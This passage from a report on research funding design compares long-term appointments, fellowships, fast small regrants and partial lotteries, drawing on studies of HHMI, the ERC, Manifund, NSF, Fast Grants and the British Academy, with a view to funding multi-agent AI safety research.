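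Ghirelli and colleagues also compared changes over time, which let them include people far from the funding cutoff. In this comparison winners did gain, but mostly after seven years or more, and only the top-ranked half gained clearly. This makes the ERC and HHMI results less contradictory than they look, because HHMI appoints only people who would rank at the top of almost any list. But the top-ranked results have the same weakness as HHMI's, because the panels may have recognized researchers who were about to do well anyway, even if their past output gave no sign of it.

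Rejected researchers also found other money. ERC winners later acknowledged more European grants in their papers than rejected applicants did, but no more funders in total. The data don't show how large those grants were. Grants have had clearer effects in countries with few alternatives. Ghirelli and colleagues cite a study of Chile, where one national fund was almost the only source of research money and winning a grant added about two papers.

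The ERC also seems to change behaviour less than its founders hoped. Marginal Revolution's *A new study of the European Research Council* (2022) quotes Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, who measured risk by the novelty of past papers. Applicants with a record of risky research were less likely to win, especially early in their careers, and winners did not take significantly more risks afterwards. Part of the reason may be that ERC winners have to compete again after five years, while Nintil puts the median HHMI investigator's support at 16 years.

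These studies count a researcher's papers on any subject, so they don't measure whether a grant changes what people work on, which is important to a safety funder. That effect could be large even if the grant doesn't change how much people publish. Suppose an economist applies for a grant to study bargaining between AI agents, loses, and writes six good papers on auctions instead. The safety field would have lost a researcher, but the ERC method would record no loss.

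### More years or more money

An HHMI appointment gives scientists more time, more money and more freedom at once, so its results can't show which of these matters. Longer ordinary grants also tend to be larger. Among 222,041 grants to large US research universities, each additional year was associated with about $500,000 more in total funding.

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham surveyed professors at the 150 US universities and colleges with the most research funding. To separate the effect of a grant's length from that of its size, they randomly varied both in a hypothetical grant and asked how it would change each professor's work.

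Longer grants made professors more willing to take on risky projects, but only if they had tenure. Larger grants led people to expand existing projects, while smaller ones made them more likely to choose subjects further from their current work. Both longer and larger grants made people less concerned with speed. But these effects were all small. Changing a grant's size or length by 15–30% moved the share of people choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

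The survey also asked how much money people would give up for more time. Myers and Tham describe the value of a grant with this formula, where A is the total amount and D is the number of years in which the researcher can spend it:

value = A^0.8 × D^0.2 (times a constant for each researcher)

For example, a funder might offer to stretch a $1 million grant from five years to six without adding money. The researcher would be equally happy with a six-year grant of

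$1,000,000 × (5/6)^(0.2/0.8) = about $955,000

So the extra year is worth about $45,000 to this researcher, close to the survey's average of $50,000. This is the value of more time to spend the same money. An extra year of salary would be worth far more.

Myers and Tham conclude that grant design affects who applies more than it affects how winners work. Their evidence is limited, since people may not do what they say they would, and one slightly longer grant is very different from 16 years of support. But it suggests that lengthening a project grant from three years to four won't reproduce HHMI's results. The finding on tenure matters most for a young field, where many researchers are students or work on short contracts. A longer research budget may do little for them unless it comes with a secure salary.

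### Choosing people in a field with few stars

HHMI could be patient because it had good reasons to expect success. It looked for scientists who had already published an important paper without their former supervisor's name on it. Few people in multi-agent safety have had time to do that, so a panel that required it would keep choosing the same small group.

A similar programme for technical safety would struggle to find reviewers. HHMI's investigators get detailed feedback from leading scientists, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that the quality of this feedback might fall if HHMI's programme grew. They also doubt that their results apply to scientists with less exceptional records.

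One alternative is to know candidates personally. Nintil describes how Warren Weaver, who ran the Rockefeller Foundation's natural science programme for more than 20 years, told his staff to visit young scientists in their laboratories and talk about them constantly with trusted colleagues. Weaver compared a fellowship decision to judging whether an egg is fresh, where any hesitation means no. This rule is a good way to avoid bad appointments, but in a young field it would exclude most newcomers, because almost any honest judgement of them involves some hesitation.

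Another approach is to fund many people and quickly drop those who show little promise. Nintil discusses a model by Vilkkumaa and co-authors in which this produces the most breakthroughs. The model assumes that the projects already exist and only need funding. In practice, researchers propose what they think a funder will support, and someone who expects a strict review after a year will not propose a five-year project. The HHMI data also suggest that a one-year review is too early, since the benefits took at least four years to appear.

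A compromise would be to make modest first awards to more people, judge them leniently at the first review, and save the long appointments for those whose work has shown promise by then. A guaranteed wind-down period would make this safer for recipients at little cost. If 15.5% of recipients left after the first term, as at HHMI, giving them two years of full pay would add 0.31 years of funding per person, or about 6% to the cost of a five-year term. If a funder taking more chances on newcomers ended 40% of appointments, the added cost would be 16%.

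### Fellowships in multi-agent safety

The closest existing scheme is the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship, which supports doctoral students working on problems that arise between AI agents with different goals. Its terms have become less generous each year.

| | 2025 round | 2026 round | 2027 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 177 | 240 | Open until 20 December 2026 |
| Fellows | 16 | 14 | Not yet chosen |
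| Living costs | Up to $40,000 a year | Up to $40,000 a year, for the top 1% of applicants | None |
| Tuition | Covered if needed | Not covered | Not covered |
| Length | Renewable for the whole PhD | Up to three years of living costs | One year, renewable |

The 2025 terms come from the Cooperative AI Foundation, and the numbers of applicants and fellows come from its announcements, *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* and *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)*, a listing, advertised living expenses for the second round without mentioning the 1% limit. With 240 applicants, the top 1% is two or three people.

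According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027*, each fellow in the next round will get $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, $600 a year for wellbeing and productivity, small equipment grants and invitations to events. The foundation announced the end of stipends without giving a reason. It may want to cut costs, since a single $40,000 stipend would pay for five of the new annual budgets. It may also think most fellows don't need a stipend. At least 21 of the 30 fellows so far were already PhD students when the foundation announced them, and many doctoral programmes pay their students.

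Small budgets are a reasonable way to keep existing students connected to the field, but they are less likely to bring in someone who has no funding or whose department will pay for a different subject. Full support is hard to find elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute's *US China AI Governance PhD Fellowship*, in a neighbouring subject, offered five years of tuition and $40,000 a year, but the institute has paused it without a return date. AI companies fund students on a larger scale. *Google backs 148 PhD fellows with $13 million for AI research* (Rojas, 2026) reports one such programme, though it covers computer science broadly.

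The Cooperative AI scheme shares some of HHMI's tolerance. Fellows can change their plans, and renewal depends on staying in the subject and on the foundation's budget, not on a list of promised results. But because students who leave the field can lose their fellowship, the share who stay while it lasts is weak evidence of what they will do afterwards, and so an unreliable measure of success.

Schmidt Sciences, one of the funders of the June 2026 multi-agent call, has dealt with the shortage of leading safety researchers by looking outside the field. Its AI2050 programme chose six senior and 22 early-career fellows in 2026, according to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. The senior fellows include Francis Bach and Bernhard Schölkopf, who direct research at major European institutes. Bach will work on auditing AI systems' actions, and Schölkopf on models that learn about cause and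 effect. Sahar Abdelnabi, an early-career fellow, will study how to stop AI agents from trusting each other too much.

AI2050 avoids having to guess who will become good, at least for its senior awards. It may also draw large research groups' attention to safety problems. The risk is that well-funded people mostly expand what they already do, as Myers and Tham's results suggest. AI2050 also supports work on AI's capabilities, so a count of its fellows would overstate the number of people it has brought into safety.

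### Where trainees go

Research training programmes teach people to do safety research before they have a record that a fellowship panel could judge. The biographies of five of the 30 Cooperative AI fellows mention one such programme, MATS. That suggests MATS is a useful route into the field, but it doesn't show how many of the five would have got there without it, or what happened to trainees who never applied for the fellowship.

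Programmes like this often report the share of their alumni who now work in the field. Readers can't tell from that figure how much difference the programme made unless it also tracks equally promising applicants it turned away.

The figures given here for the Cooperative AI fellowship, AI2050 and MATS have no comparison group. The HHMI, Pioneer and ERC studies all have one, though only the ERC study could compare applicants just above and below a funding cutoff. The Cooperative AI Foundation could build a comparison group fairly easily, because it turned down 161 applications in the first round and 226 in the second. It could take the 30 best rejected applicants and check in 2029 how many of them, and how many of the 30 fellows, are still publishing on interacting agents. With groups that small, chance could produce a gap of about 25 percentage points, so the foundation could detect only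 a large effect. It would need several more rounds to detect a moderate one.

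## Small fast grants decided by one or two people: Manifund's regrantors

Fellowships take months to award, and some work in a young field costs too little to justify the wait. In October 2023 Joel Becker, a regrantor for the US charity Manifund, granted Rob Long $7,200 of other people's money so that Long could spend five weeks studying AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. Becker made the decision alone. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and evaluated the welfare of one of Anthropic's models.

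Manifund has run regranting for AI safety every year since 2023. In a fundraising post, Manifund (2026) reports that 13 regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving spends far more, but a regrant is often the first money a project gets.

### From recommendation to payment

A regrant usually goes through four steps:

1. A donor gives money to Manifund, which divides it among the regrantors. Large donors can also back or nominate particular people.
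2. A regrantor approaches someone promising, or picks a proposal from Manifund's website, and publishes the amount and the reasons for the grant.
3. Manifund checks that the grant is legal, benefits the public and fits its mission. It can veto a grant but Manifund says it will "strongly defer" to the regrantor. Donors have no veto.
4. The recipient signs an agreement and withdraws the money.

Manifund's fastest grants reach the recipient's bank account within a week of the recommendation (Manifund, 2025). The Alignment Project allowed far more time than that for its decisions alone.

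Manifund chooses most of the regrantors itself. It looks for people who spot good projects early, have at least five hours a month to spare, and know places or subjects that other funders miss. It mostly avoids professional grantmakers because they already have money to give. The first round, in 2023, had 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. Austin Chen was running the project, and one commenter on the launch post objected that his wife had a $50,000 budget and little experience. Chen replied that he and his wife had budgets mainly so they could test their own website as users.

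Regrantors declare conflicts of interest in a section of each grant's public write-up. They may fund projects they advise, although Manifund holds these grants to a stricter standard and generally doesn't let regrantors pay their own salaries. Kidd, who helps run MATS, disclosed that the success of the projects he funds probably affects whether he remains a regrantor. But declaring a conflict doesn't remove it, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 of his budget to a publishing project at his own centre.

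### The Timaeus calculation

Manifund's best-known success is Timaeus, a group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training. Four regrantors gave it about $143,000 in August 2023. In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new alignment research organization to which Coefficient Giving had granted $160 million. Manifund (2026) asked what the 2023 grant would be worth if Timaeus had been a start-up and the grant an investment:

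- Timaeus's share of Resolution: $160 million × 20% = $32 million
- Growth since 2023: $32 million / $599,700 = 53 times
- Value of the regrantors' stake: $143,000 × 53 = $7.6 million

The $599,700 is everything Timaeus raised in 2023. Since Manifund's regrants totalled $5.2 million, the post concludes that this one grant more than justified the cost of the whole programme.

The result depends heavily on the 20%, which is a guess. Manifund calls the figure conservative, because about half of Resolution's founding team seems to have come from Timaeus. But if the figure were below about 14%, the stake would no longer cover the $5.2 million.

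The calculation also leaves out dilution. When a start-up raises money it issues new shares, so earlier investors own a smaller fraction of the company. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself each year. If that fraction was 20%, after further rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026 the first investors would have kept 51% of their original stake (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

| Assumptions | Value of the 2023 stake |
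|---|---|
| Timaeus gets 50% of the credit, no dilution | $19.1 million |
| 20% of the credit, no dilution (Manifund's version) | $7.6 million |
| 20% of the credit, with dilution | $3.9 million |
| 10% of the credit, with dilution | $2.0 million |

A more basic problem is that a grant is a cost. Investors who pay a high price for shares expect to get their money back, so the price is some evidence of future profits. Coefficient Giving's $160 million shows that its staff have high hopes for Resolution, which has just started work. Grants have also become larger across the field, and Coefficient Giving's safety commitments are on course to rise about sixfold between 2024 and 2026. Almost any group that survived would therefore have had some of the 53-fold growth.

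The calculation also doesn't account for what would have happened without the regrant. Timaeus's proposal on Manifund mentions similar requests to two other funders. One of them, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, gave $455,000 later that autumn. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, a review written for Manifund itself, Richardson (2025) thought Timaeus would probably have got its other funding anyway. Jesse Hoogland, who leads Timaeus, says the money let the team start months earlier and played a significant part in winning later grants.

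If the regrant's only effect was to bring Timaeus forward by three months, the gain was three months of the group's work, worth about $150,000 at the 2023 level of funding. That is close to what the regrantors paid. The gain would be larger if Timaeus stayed three months ahead as it grew, but the return would still be much less than 53-fold.

### Counting the other grants

Manifund was raising money when it published the calculation, and it chose its examples with hindsight. It had an AI model rank its past regrants and presented six of the top eight. By the amounts in the post, these six cost about $741,000, or 14% of the total. It is fair to compare one big success with the cost of the whole programme, as venture investors do, but the best of 201 projects would probably look impressive even if the regrantors had no special talent for picking.

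Two of the other examples are more convincing than Timaeus because people outside the projects use the results. Hendrycks gave $190,000 to a doctoral student and an undergraduate to build WMDP, a set of 3,600 questions about dangerous knowledge that became the standard test for research on making models forget such knowledge. Neuronpedia's first funding was $2,500, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use its tools for studying models' internals. A field with few shared tests would gain a lot from a few grants like these, though nobody knows whether another funder would have paid for them a little later.

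A fairer count would cover every grant from 2023, each at the same time after payment, say three years. It would measure whether the recipients still work on safety and whether anyone else uses what they made. People who posted proposals in the same months and got little or nothing could serve as a comparison group.

Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million, with dates, amounts and often the regrantor's reasons, but it doesn't consistently record results. Information about those depends on reports from recipients. For instance, Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* covers a second Manifund request, which sought $670,000 and raised $80,680. Of the four projects it proposed, two contributed to published papers, and the team never built the third or started the fourth as planned. If every grant had a report this candid, a proper count of results would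 be possible.

In the 2025 cycle, which ran until June 2026, regrantors made 146 grants totaling $2.0 million. About three-quarters of the grants were for $10,000 or less, but eight projects received more than half of the money. The largest recipient was Forethought, a research group that received $365,000 from five regrantors, including $200,000 from one of them. Richardson's review had recommended small grants to many projects, and Chen also warned about large grants from a single busy regrantor to well-funded organizations.

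### What NSF officers did without reviewers

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in the United States, has a much larger record of grants decided by individuals. From 1990 to 2006, its staff could make small exploratory grants without asking outside reviewers. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) describes 4,972 of these grants, worth $284 million. For most of that time, the limit was $200,000 over two years, and proposals were only a few pages long.

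Wagner and Alexander linked more than 10% of the grants to "transformative" results. One early grant helped show that DNA passing through a tiny pore could be detected and measured, which became the basis of a new sequencing method. They had expected about 10% of projects to have significant outcomes and 1% to have spectacular ones. Because the programme did better than they thought a risky one should, they concluded that officers were still avoiding risk.

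That 10% calls for caution because the evaluators found candidates through what recipients and NSF officers said about their own projects, then checked citations and other documents. They also had no control group, so they couldn't tell whether ordinary NSF grants would have done worse. Most applicants had talked to an officer before applying, and officers turned down many weak ideas in those conversations. This helps explain why 76% of proposals succeeded in 2005, but the rejected ideas left no record to study.

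There is better evidence on whether officers can pick unusual projects. *Evaluating a Grant Selection Process for NSF Inspire* describes a test of a different NSF programme for high-risk research. Experts scored 50 short project summaries without knowing which programme had funded each one, and rated the programme's projects as riskier and more original than matched projects. This shows that a funder can select for risk, but it doesn't show that the risks paid off.

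The exploratory grants seem to have been most useful as a first step. Two-thirds of the recipients who answered a survey had used the results in a regular proposal or planned to. Of those who had applied, 73% won funding and 9% were still waiting. Several of the successes came from mid-career researchers trying a new direction, the kind of people a young safety field wants to attract. But the grants were too short to train many students, so they are a poor way to produce the field's next generation.

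NSF officers could have used this freedom far more. A 2001 review found that exploratory grants took up 0.6% of the agency's budget, although the rules allowed 5%. The NSF later replaced them with two similar schemes, and its director urged officers to spend up to 5% on those. *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF*, from the Good Science Project, reports that spending on them stayed below 3% even in 2020, when the pandemic created a need for speed. Wagner and Alexander suspect that the agency didn't reward officers for taking risks. Manifund's regrantors can use their budgets only for grants of this kind, and they spent nearly all of the money in the 2025 cycle.

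### Fast Grants and its survey

Fast Grants tried to bring the same speed to an open call. The economist Tyler Cowen, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu started it in April 2020 to fund research on COVID-19. They wrote in the online magazine Future (2021) that the application form took less than 30 minutes and that the first decisions came within 48 hours, though later rounds took up to two weeks. They raised over $50 million and made more than 260 grants.

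At least three reviewers read each application that won, but the programme didn't require them to agree. It looked for projects that one or two reviewers strongly wanted to fund, which avoids averaging away unusual ideas. The 20 reviewers, mostly early in their careers, shared more than 6,000 applications and spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours each. That comes to 400 to 800 hours in all, or roughly four to eight minutes per application, including second and third readings.

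The founders surveyed recipients and report that 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, while 32% said it would have happened a few months later. The news story *COVID ‘Fast Grants’ sped up pandemic science* (2021) gives 67% for the first figure and puts the number of respondents at about 80, less than a third of the recipients. The respondents had reason to be grateful to the funder surveying them. The survey also left out applicants who were turned down. The founders think most recipients might have found money eventually, and their best guess is that the grants sped up some important work by perhaps six months.

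Fast Grants had other limits that matter for a young field. Applicants had to run their own laboratories and already be working on COVID-19, so the reviewers didn't have to judge beginners. Although the scoring ignored prestige, a large share of the money went to people at the top 20 institutions. Despite the quick funding, few of the drug trials that Fast Grants funded took place, mostly because university ethics boards were slow to approve them.

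Even so, Fast Grants shows that a funder can decide quickly and still accept applications from strangers. To do this, it needed a short form, a firm eligibility rule and 20 people who were free for a week.

### When a large funder works this way

Coefficient Giving now works in a similar way on a much larger scale. A grant usually needs only one sign-off beyond the investigator's, and the one for Jacob Tsimerman's institute was approved in 12 days. Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations and removed steps for grants that are clearly good enough. Its grants have grown at the same time, and most of those over $20 million for AI safety and other catastrophic risks were made in 2026.

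The usual argument for letting one person decide is that a mistake costs little. This is true of a $7,200 grant, and was roughly true of the NSF's grants because they were capped. The argument is much weaker for Tsimerman's $10 million, which is about twice what Manifund's regrantors have given away since 2023. Coefficient Giving can limit the loss by paying in stages, and it calls the $10 million an initial grant. But an institute that has hired staff is hard to stop, and its founders will expect more money.

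FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong record, because it lacked the capacity to evaluate more, according to its *Grantmaking* page. The four grants listed went to people at Berkeley, Santa Barbara, Maryland and ETH Zurich. Nomination spares hundreds of people the work of writing proposals that will fail, but it also excludes anyone the nominators don't know. FAR.AI planned to add public calls. Open Philanthropy provided the programme's $12 million, so the nominators widened the search for researchers without adding a new source of money.

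### Closed networks and missing checks

Manifund's regrantors got some of their best information through personal ties. Evan Hubinger, the main funder of Timaeus in 2023, had mentored Hoogland through MATS and knew his work better than all but a few reviewers of an open call could have. Open Philanthropy says in a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy that its own staff's close ties supply useful context but also create conflicts.

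These ties also make agreement among regrantors less informative than it looks. Richardson counts support from several regrantors as extra evidence for a project. But Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* says two of Timaeus's four backers, Rachel Weinberg and Ryan Kidd, added money because Hubinger had endorsed the project. Their decisions were therefore not independent of his. Kidd also helped run MATS, and Hubinger went on to advise Timaeus.

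Manifund recruits regrantors from its own network. Many of the 2025 regrantors had earlier received regrants, and Manifund's list *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) includes Hoogland and Long. Good founders may well recognize other good founders, but they also tend to know people who work on similar problems in similar ways. Manifund acknowledges in the list that it needs more people from other fields and countries.

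Multi-agent safety has received little of this money. Only three of the 146 grants in the 2025 cycle have titles that clearly refer to it, and they total about $12,000, or 0.6% of the money. None of the first ten regrantors announced for 2025 came from an organization devoted to the subject. In 2023, a commenter on the Manifund launch post asked for a regrantor from cooperative AI research and declared a personal interest in getting one. Giving a $100,000 budget to a regrantor who knows game theorists and economists would be a cheap way to find out whether good small projects are going unfunded.

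Manifund wants successful regrantors to control more money, and some commenters on the Timaeus post suggest that large funders should repay whoever backed a project first. Small funders now have a reason to hold back if they expect Coefficient Giving to fund a project, and repayment would reward them for moving first. But it would also reward them for guessing what Coefficient Giving likes. A regrantor who backed a good project that the large funder disliked would get nothing back, although finding such projects is one of the main reasons to have regrantors.

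Publishing every grant is a useful check, but only when the details are public. Leopold Aschenbrenner's $200,000 regrant to the research group Epoch AI paid for a new benchmark whose details were confidential, so outsiders could not judge the grant. Manifund could have someone with no ties to the network review a random tenth of its grants, including confidential ones, a year after payment. For a cycle like 2025, that would mean about 15 reviews, and it would not delay any payments.

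## Choosing by lottery: the British Academy trial

Regrantors mostly fund people they or their friends already know. A partial lottery instead leaves the final choice to chance. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its £10,000 research grants this way since 2022. It has published figures on who applies and who wins, but it can't yet tell whether the research has got better or worse.

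### The case for a draw

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, proposed a lottery for the NIH. They accept that reviewers can spot a proposal that is infeasible or badly conceived, but argue that reviewers can't reliably rank the good ones. When reviewers have to rank them anyway, one hostile reviewer can get a proposal rejected. In their view, the existing system is already a lottery "without the benefits of being random". They conclude that a draw among the good proposals would do little harm to quality, save the time spent on ranking, and keep reviewers' biases out of the final choice.

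If the NIH could fund 10% of applications, reviewers would put perhaps the top 20–30% into the draw. Applicants who lost could enter the next draw four months later without rewriting anything, but each person could enter only one application at a time. New investigators could have their own draw with better odds. Reviewers would write critiques only for the proposals they rejected, so panels would no longer need to meet and argue over rankings.

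The loss in quality from a lottery depends on how well scores predict results and how many proposals enter the pool. For a funder that can fund 19% of proposals, the table shows how much average project value falls if it draws from a pool instead of taking the highest scores. Losses are in standard deviations of project value and assume that scores follow a bell curve.

| Pool for the draw | Loss if scores and value correlate at 0.1 | Loss if they correlate at 0.3 |
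|---|---|---|
| Top 60% | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Top 40% | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Top 25% | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The losses are small in the first column, which roughly matches what Fang's team found among the NIH's top-scoring grants. But if scores are moderately informative, a wide pool leads to fairly large losses.

Recent evidence suggests that reviewers' scores in AI research have some value. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers rejected by a leading machine-learning conference and asked which ones a funder with a few extra places should have picked. The papers with the best average scores later ranked 6.6 to 10.7 percentile points higher for citations than a random draw would have. This probably overstates the disadvantage of a partial lottery, because Wang's draw included the weakest papers. The papers were also finished work, which is easier to judge than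 a plan, and Wang could find no citation record for about 30% of them. Still, a safety funder shouldn't assume that its reviewers' rankings are worthless.

### How the Academy's scheme works

The British Academy's small research grants pay for expenses such as travel, data and research assistance for up to two years, but not for the researcher's own salary. Under its *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026*, assessors first decide whether each application is good enough to fund, based on the quality of the proposal, the applicant's record, the method, the timescale and the costs. Every application that passes then enters a draw, with no extra weight for the better ones.

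The British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) compares the scheme before and after the change.

| | Before the lottery | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per round | About 600 | Over 1,100 |
| Asian or Asian British researchers, share of applications | 13% | 19% |
| Asian or Asian British researchers, share of awards | 11% | 17% |
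| Black or Black British researchers, share of applications | 3% | 4% |
| Black or Black British researchers, share of awards | 2% | 3% |
| Awards outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, or to independent scholars | 85% | 87% |

The Academy describes the rise in applicants as about 70%, although its own figures imply more than 80%. Around 60% of applicants have passed the threshold in each round.

Applications might have risen anyway, for example because other money became scarce. To account for this, Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025) compared the scheme with two Academy fellowships that had no lottery (*Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*). They attribute about 500 extra applicants a year to the change. Applicant numbers rose in every demographic group they examined, most steeply among Asian and British Asian researchers. Emond works for the Academy,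 but the comparison is still a better test than a before-and-after count.

The draw seems to have barely changed different groups' relative odds of winning an award. Before the trial, Asian researchers' share of awards was 85% of their share of applications (11/13). Afterwards it was 89% (17/19), which is hardly different given the rounding. Most of their gain in awards therefore came from more of them applying. A fair draw gives everyone in it the same odds, so the remaining gap must come from the threshold stage or from chance.

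### Odds and workload

In the 2025–26 round, the British Academy made 244 awards, with a success rate of 19%. If the usual 60% passed the threshold, the odds were:

- Applications: 244 / 0.19 = about 1,284
- Applications in the draw: 1,284 × 0.60 = about 770
- Chance of winning once in the draw: 244 / 770 = 32%, or roughly one in three

About 526 fundable projects therefore received no funding. Applicants can resubmit them once without changes, but each project must pass the threshold again. An applicant certain to pass both times would have a 54% chance of winning at least once (1 − 0.68²).

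More applications also mean more work for assessors, and saving their time was one of the reasons for the trial. Simon Swain, himself an assessor, announced the scheme in *The British Academy is trialling a new, fairer method* (2022) and acknowledged there that finding time to assess applications is difficult. A yes-or-no judgement is quicker than a ranking, but if applications double, assessors save time overall only if they spend less than half as long on each one. The director of the Leverhulme Trust, which helps fund the grants, says the burden has fallen but doesn't say by how many hours. After the 2026 round, unsuccessful applicants will have to wait a full round before resubmitting the same proposal, which suggests that volume has become a problem.

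The Academy has extended the trial to 2028 because three years was too short to judge research from two-year grants. The British Academy's *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements* (2026) gives an average of 2.5 publications per award. This figure alone doesn't show whether the grants caused the publications, but comparing winners with people who lost the draw would. It also doesn't show whether the lottery lowered quality, which is harder to test because it requires a comparison with projects chosen by ranking.

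### Other places to put the draw

Other funders use lotteries quite differently, and in some of them chance decides very little.

| Scheme | What reviewers do | What the draw does |
|---|---|---|
| British Academy | Pass about 60% | Picks about one in three of those |
| New Zealand Explorer Grants, 2013–19 | Pass 22% | Picks 65% of those |
| Swiss National Science Foundation fellowships | Rank the applications | Settled 8 of 134 cases in one study |
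| German Freiraum teaching grants, 2024 | Judge full proposals after the draw | Picks 9% of short entries before review |

New Zealand's Health Research Council was the first major government funder to use a lottery. Since 2013 it has drawn lots to award Explorer Grants of NZ$150,000 to health projects that could be "transformative". Three panel members read each application without seeing the applicant's name, and two must approve it before it enters the draw. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, report that panels turned down 308 of 394 applications and only 30 lost in the draw, so reviewers decided far more of the outcomes than chance did.

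Liu and colleagues also surveyed applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 63% accepted the lottery for these grants, but only 40% wanted it for other types of grant. Support was higher among winners (78%) than among people the panel had rejected (44%).

In the survey, 75% of the New Zealand applicants said the lottery made no difference to the time they spent applying, which weakens one argument for lotteries. According to the University of Washington, Gross and Bergstrom's contest theory suggests that a partial lottery could spare researchers much of the work of applying, since they gain nothing by polishing a proposal that will pass anyway. But the New Zealand applicants still had to get past a strict panel, and few could be sure of doing so.

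Explorer Grants were still being awarded in 2026, when seven University of Auckland projects were among the winners. Their future is less certain because the government plans to close the council and move its funding elsewhere (eHealthNews.nz, *Changes ahead for health research funding*, 2026).

A partial lottery for unconventional research at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation coincided with a rise in women's share of approved proposals. The foundation says women submitted one in six of the proposals it approved before 2017 and one in four afterwards, in line with their share of applicants. The foundation had worried that reviewers seek consensus and judge ideas by the standards of their own discipline. Recipients thought the draw helped niche subjects, according to Times Higher Education's *German funder sees early success in grant-by-lottery trial*. That would be useful for multi-agent safety,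 where a panel of machine-learning researchers might undervalue an economist's proposal.

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses chance more sparingly. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) describes a method for estimating how uncertain each proposal's rank is and drawing lots only among those too close to the funding line to separate. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that panels drew lots for only 6% of applications. Some panel members had reservations at first, but acceptance grew. This approach sacrifices very little quality, but it also saves little work because reviewers still have to score every proposal.

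### Drawing lots before review

A German foundation went furthest in saving work. For its Freiraum programme, which funds new ideas for university teaching, it asked applicants for 1,500 characters and drew lots before anyone judged the ideas. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (Luebber, Krach and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 round. The foundation drew 500 of the 5,792 eligible entries, received 461 full proposals and funded 152.

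Luebber and colleagues estimate that the process cost €4.2 million in people's time, 68% less than the €13.1 million it would have cost if applicants had gone straight to full proposals. Women's share of awards rose from 38% in 2022 to 47% in 2024, but the 2022 round was first come, first served, so the change may partly reflect the end of a race to submit. Applicants split almost evenly between this system and ordinary review.

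Applicants and their collaborators reported spending about 10.7 hours on each short entry, or roughly 65,000 hours for all 6,033. Full proposals took about 72 hours each, or 33,000 in total. Altogether, applicants spent about twice as long on entries whose text had no effect on the draw as on the proposals that reviewers read. These totals are rough because the survey had a low response rate. A funder that draws first could probably ask for little more than a name and a title.

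This design suits a programme with thousands of adequate applicants, but it would be a poor choice for multi-agent safety. If only ten applicants in a call could do excellent work, a lottery that selected 9% of applicants would on average reject about nine of those ten without anyone reading their applications.

### Objections and repairs

The most natural complaint about a draw is that it is unfair to the best proposals, since an outstanding proposal to the British Academy has the same one-in-three chance as one that barely passed. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) argues that a funder should never support a proposal while rejecting one that is clearly stronger, and that simple draws above a threshold can break this rule. Ten of the New Zealand applicants suggested fixing this by funding the stand-out proposals directly and holding a draw for the rest.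 The directly funded group should be small, because panels often disagree about which proposals stand out.

Thresholds also make lotteries sensitive to small differences in review scores. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) tested existing designs on real reviews from two AI conferences and the Swiss foundation. Changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points, even though lotteries are supposed to make such small differences matter less.

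They propose making each applicant's chance rise steadily with the score. Suppose five proposals score 9, 8, 6, 5 and 3 out of 10, and there are two grants. The funder adds 25 percentage points of chance for each point of score, then shifts all the chances up or down by the same amount until they total 200%, enough for two grants, keeping each between 0 and 100%. The chances are 100%, 75%, 25%, 0% and 0%. If a reviewer raises the third proposal from 6 to 7, its chance goes from 25% to 42%. Under a rule that funds the 9 and draws lots for the second grant among other proposals scoring at least 7, the same change would raise its chance from 0 to 50%. The smoother rule needs numerical scores, so it would bring back some of the work that a yes-or-no decision avoids.

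Losing detailed feedback matters less when applicants still learn why they were rejected. The British Academy now tells rejected applicants which criteria they failed, and tells those who lost the draw that their work was fundable. Applicants in the second group get no advice, but they learn that their idea is worth keeping. The Academy's chief executive says rejected applicants now accept the result more readily (Times Higher Education, *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, 2025). A young field still loses something if reviewers stop writing detailed comments, since newcomers learn the field's standards partly from those comments.

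Lotteries are poorly suited to large grants. When a funder makes hundreds of £10,000 awards, each mistake costs little, and good and bad luck roughly even out. A funder choosing one of three research centres can't rely on this averaging, and will also want to negotiate over leadership and plans.

A lottery can protect a risky, unusual proposal from being ranked last, but only if reviewers have let it into the pool. New Zealand addresses this by making "transformative" one of its two entry criteria. Some funders prefer a golden ticket, which lets one reviewer push through a proposal the others would reject. Denmark's Villum Foundation has used one since 2017, and the US National Science Foundation has proposed trials. In Wang's data, papers with one unusually keen reviewer received about as many citations on average as a random draw, after adjusting for their average review score. But golden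 tickets are meant to find rare breakthroughs, which average citations can miss.

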